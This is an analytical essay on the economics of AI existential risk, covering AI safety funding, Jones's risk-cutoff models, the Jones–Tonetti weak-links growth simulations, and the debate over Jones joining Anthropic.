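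Large budgets might even do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, since people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's formula excludes this possibility by assuming that more spending always lowers the risk, which is a serious omission for a budget of this size.

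### Current spending

The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated from grant databases that the world spent just over $100 million on reducing AI's existential risk in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article syndicated in DT Next. One percent of US GDP was then about $300 billion.

Funding has grown quickly since. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donors in 2026, its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* from July 2026 suggest about $350 million more through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. With some smaller funders, the total is roughly $1.5 billion, or about 0.005% of US GDP. This may count some grants twice, and it leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and AI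 companies' spending on their own safety research.

The field would struggle to absorb 200 times as much. Coefficient Giving's staff say they need more people to find and assess projects, and they closed an open call for proposals to spend more time seeking out projects themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a recommended grant of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. At that rate, 1% of US GDP would support nearly 9,000 such labs. The field could spend money faster on computing power than on hiring, though that alone wouldn't make the research effective.

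Funding for AI safety may keep rising. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year across many causes, with only part of it going to AI safety. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that major donors' wealth depends heavily on AI, so a crash in the industry could also shrink safety budgets.

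### Who would pay

Governments could spend far more than philanthropists, but their record on extinction risks is poor. Chevalier looked at asteroid defense, where one country's spending protects other countries too. By a rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. At that value, optimal spending in his baseline would be zero even without the correction for ten years of costs.

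This shows what governments do, which may not be what they should do. Chevalier suggested that people may find extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also rely on others to pay. The incentives are worse with AI, because if one country restrains its AI companies, others may take more risks to get ahead.

AI companies also have too little reason to pay for safety, because a company earns the profits from a more powerful model while everybody bears the risk. Jones pointed to this as an externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on outsiders. He asked whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He didn't propose a rate. Lashkari put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so raising another 1% of GDP from the chips would have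 roughly doubled the cost of that investment. A tax of that size would probably slow AI development as well as pay for research.

Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, by then more than $310 billion a year, in a January 2026 article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026). He said he couldn't give an exact figure, but that the right amount was far above current spending and that even a 1% risk would justify large measures. He described the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company keeps racing because slowing down wouldn't stop its rivals, and it may believe that it is safer than they are. Besides the GPU tax, he suggested international agreements and institutions like those that control nuclear weapons, but acknowledged that AI may be harder to contain because billions of people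 could have access to it.

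## 2026: why AI may raise growth slowly, and the dispute over Jones's views

The cutoffs in *The AI Dilemma* assume that AI immediately raises growth to 10% or makes income infinite. Jones's 2026 work suggests that such growth could be decades away. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured how much automation has added to US growth since 1950 and used the result to simulate the effects of AI. They expect growth to speed up only slowly because of weak links.

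Their paper is a draft, and its estimates are still changing. According to the February abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. The March 29 version lowers that minimum to 3 points.

### Why infinite software adds so little

The model uses the weak-links formula from 2017 in a slightly different notation:

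Y = (∑ Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (It has nothing to do with the σ in the earlier condition for a singularity.) When σ is below 1, the exponent on each task is negative, and a negative exponent turns an infinite quantity into zero. With two tasks and a σ of one half, for example, the formula becomes

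1/Y = 1/X₁ + 1/X₂

If X₁ is infinite, its term disappears and Y equals X₂. If X₁ is large but finite, Y is a little less than X₂. Output therefore can't exceed the amount of the scarcer task.

The same formula shows what an unlimited supply of one task would be worth. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the share of GDP that pays for that task. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would remove 2% of 1/Y. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. For any task with a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

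(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti also applied this to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assumed such work accounts for half of all labor income, or a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential and both gains are infinite. The results therefore depend heavily on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. One survey of the evidence found a mean of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and two other studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these estimates are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

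Computers provide further evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the formula predicts for a σ below 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether people in 1970, had they known how far computing prices would fall, would have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

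The 19% is probably too low even if σ is 0.3, because the calculation assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to explain total factor productivity, the part of growth that more machines and more or better-educated workers don't account for. In US private business it grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split it as follows:

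productivity growth = b + k · m

The term b covers people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements. The term m is how much faster machines improve than people, and k is capital's share of income, which averaged 0.35.

To find b, they needed to know how fast machines had taken over human tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of having research assistants search the literature. The tool first listed essential tasks for each industry, including only tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in a series of years. On average, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

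When people have fewer tasks to do, there is more labor for each one. In the model, this raises labor productivity by 1.7%/(1−σ), or about 2.4% a year. Measured labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew only 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% for b. Nearly all productivity growth must then come from machines, and m is 3.6% a year.

This step assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

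In the model, automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti tested how much those later gains matter by freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 but letting machines improve at their historical rate. In this scenario, machines become so cheap at the old tasks that capital's share of income in 2023 is almost zero, compared with an actual 42%, and further improvements hardly matter. Productivity growth loses 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87% when calculated from unrounded figures. Freezing automation in 1987 instead removes 57% of later productivity growth in the car industry, 50% in retail and 20% in computers.

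The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, m drops to 0.1% a year, and the calculation no longer shows that freezing automation would have reduced growth much. The draft reports no repeated runs of the ChatGPT exercise, though the authors plan them. Its sample prompt for the car industry refers to the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture prompt.

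### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Output then rises and pays for more research, in a loop they call a flywheel.

In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the other, machines across the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

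The second simulation begins in 2020, so it already implies growth of about 5% in 2026, more than twice the long-run US rate. The 2060 date is therefore early even for an economy that starts behaving like the computer industry now.

A number that the authors call Φ determines whether growth explodes. It measures how strongly the flywheel feeds on itself, and it is roughly

Φ ≈ [human improvement + (automation rate)/(1−σ)] / (initial GDP growth)

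If human improvement is 0.5% a year and GDP growth is 3%, Φ is about 0.95 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%. Growth accelerates until income is infinite if Φ is above 1, and settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth if Φ is below 1. With population growth of 1%, the historical case gives a long-run growth rate of 19% a year, though only after a very long transition.

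The rough formula puts Φ above 1 if the automation rate is 1.8% instead of 1.7%. The data can't distinguish between the two rates, so the historical simulation provides little evidence about whether growth eventually explodes. Its near-term forecast is more robust. Jones and Tonetti tried versions where machines eventually do everything, where a few tasks always need people, and where the human share only approaches zero. The three paths are almost the same for 75 years.

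### Is the forecast too slow or too fast?

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) used an earlier version of the paper to explain why AI researchers expect so much more growth than economists do. In that version, AI made output 4% higher by 2040. Coey traced the disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint.

After hearing Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor argued in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that growth would be faster. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of the paper that the post discusses (9.6% in the March draft). The main reason for the gap is that the blogger expects automation much earlier than Jones does.

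In the model, if capital's share of income is stable, 30% growth requires machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, five times the computer industry's rate. Cognitive work alone wouldn't be enough, because the 48% gain from infinite cognitive work, spread over the 14 years to 2040, adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. For the forecast to hold, robots would also have to advance quickly, or tasks would have to substitute for one another much more easily than they have in the past.

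Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes seriously the possibility that faster research might provide the robots. The essay, released as a working paper in January and published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer, describes a future in which millions of AI "geniuses" discover new drugs and design better robots, which then take over physical work. It cites the evaluation group METR, which measures the longest software projects that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need to do them. That length rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026. If AI improves similarly at other kinds of work, the past pace of automation is a poor guide to its future pace.

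But the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas rejected forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported in September. They noted that becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. Even in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation, income per person only about triples between 2025 and 2040.

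Jones expects something between rapid acceleration and business as usual. He points out that US growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet, perhaps because growth would have slowed without them as ideas became harder to find. Factories also needed decades to reorganize around electric motors. But if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year.

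This middle view seems more reasonable than either simulation alone. METR's figures show that the pace of automation in software has changed, but the computer industry's falling share of income shows that an abundance of one input can do little for the rest of the economy.

### Slower benefits and faster harms

Weak links delay the benefits of AI until machines can do nearly everything. The essay argues that they may also make the harms arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth, but a malicious user could use it to attack the financial system or a virology lab.

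In the production formula, losing software can hurt the economy far more than gaining it can help. At a σ of one half, infinite software makes the economy 2% richer. Losing 90% of software makes it 15% poorer, and losing 99% makes it 66% poorer, if nobody finds a way to work around the loss. Defenders can use AI too, and they may be able to repair the damage quickly. Still, a dangerous AI could arrive while growth is close to 2%.

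Slower growth also lowers the risk worth taking. In Jones's 2024 formula, with γ at 2 and mortality unchanged, welfare without AI is 325 per person. If AI raises growth to 5%, welfare is 350 − 1/0.07, or about 335.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/335.7, or 3.2%. The table applies the formula to other growth rates and to the paths in the two simulations, but only the 4.9% figure is Jones's own result.

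| Growth with AI | Risk cutoff (δ*) at γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% at once | 4.9% |
| 5% at once | 3.2% |
| 3% at once | 1.5% |
| Computer-industry simulation | about 4% |
| Historical simulation | about 0.5% |

Infinite income that arrives after 40 years justifies less existential risk than 10% growth that starts immediately, because people discount distant gains and ordinary growth would have provided part of the gain by then.

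Slow growth matters much less if AI also halves mortality. The cutoff is then about 27% with 3% growth and 29% with 10% growth, because almost all of the benefit comes from longer lives. But medicine has weak links too, such as clinical trials. If they delay the fall in mortality, they also lower the maximum risk worth taking.

### The move to Anthropic

On June 30, 2026, Jones went on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. According to a disclosure in the published essay, Anthropic contacted him about a possible job after the essay was finished and in proof, and he would also take leave from the National Bureau of Economic Research and work as a paid employee of Anthropic.

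The news drew attention to a sentence from *The A.I. Dilemma*. Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, quoted it in a June 25 social media post, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*. Jones had concluded that, with log utility, it would be "optimal to take a 1 in 3 chance of ending human existence" for a two-thirds chance of living standards 55 times higher.

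The technology site Futurism also covered the story. Kovalenko (2026), in *An "Acceptable" 33 Percent Probability of Human Extinction*, relays Futurism's report in Russian and includes the preceding sentence from the paper, which explains that the risk is 1% a year for 40 years. Kovalenko then concludes that Jones finds a 33% chance of extinction acceptable. According to PlayGround.ru's *Anthropic Economist Calls Risk of Human Extinction "Optimal" for the Sake of Superintelligent AI*, the attention followed a Financial Times article about Jones's research. Jones doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

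The quotation is accurate, and both Miotti and Kovalenko kept the words "with log utility", but few readers would know how much those words matter. With γ at 2, the same model gives a total risk of 4%. Jones described the 1% yearly risk as made up, and if the risk is 2% a year, the planner never uses AI.

The one-in-three result also requires very fast growth. Because a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, the planner won't run AI at a yearly risk of 1% unless growth exceeds 6%. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the planner would refuse even with log utility. Jones's later work makes growth above 6% look unlikely for some time.

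So the sentence describes what one set of assumptions implies, and it is wrong to present it as Jones's view of how much risk humanity should take. But the critics' complaint is reasonable, because "optimal" is his word, and in his other model a risk of about 25% to 30% is acceptable at a γ of 2 if AI halves mortality, a result that doesn't depend on log utility. Kovalenko quotes a social media user who objected that extinction isn't like poker, where a good bet pays off over many hands. Expected utility theory applies to single gambles too, but it doesn't explain why a planner may take this one for people who would refuse it.

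Some of the concern is about conflicts of interest, since Anthropic profits from the technology whose risks Jones studies. The papers at issue came out before he joined. His work on existential risk dates from 2023 to 2025, and the essay's working paper and the draft with Tonetti date from early 2026. Their conclusions also aren't especially convenient for an AI company, since Jones suggested taxing the chips Anthropic depends on and forecasts slower growth than many people in the industry expect.

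The dates can't show whether Anthropic's interests will affect his later work. An employer can influence which questions a researcher asks and which results he publishes, even without changing any numbers. The draft with Tonetti is the most open to this influence because it is unfinished and its forecasts depend heavily on judgments about σ and the pace of automation. Publishing the full ChatGPT results and the simulation code would let outsiders check any changes made after June 30.
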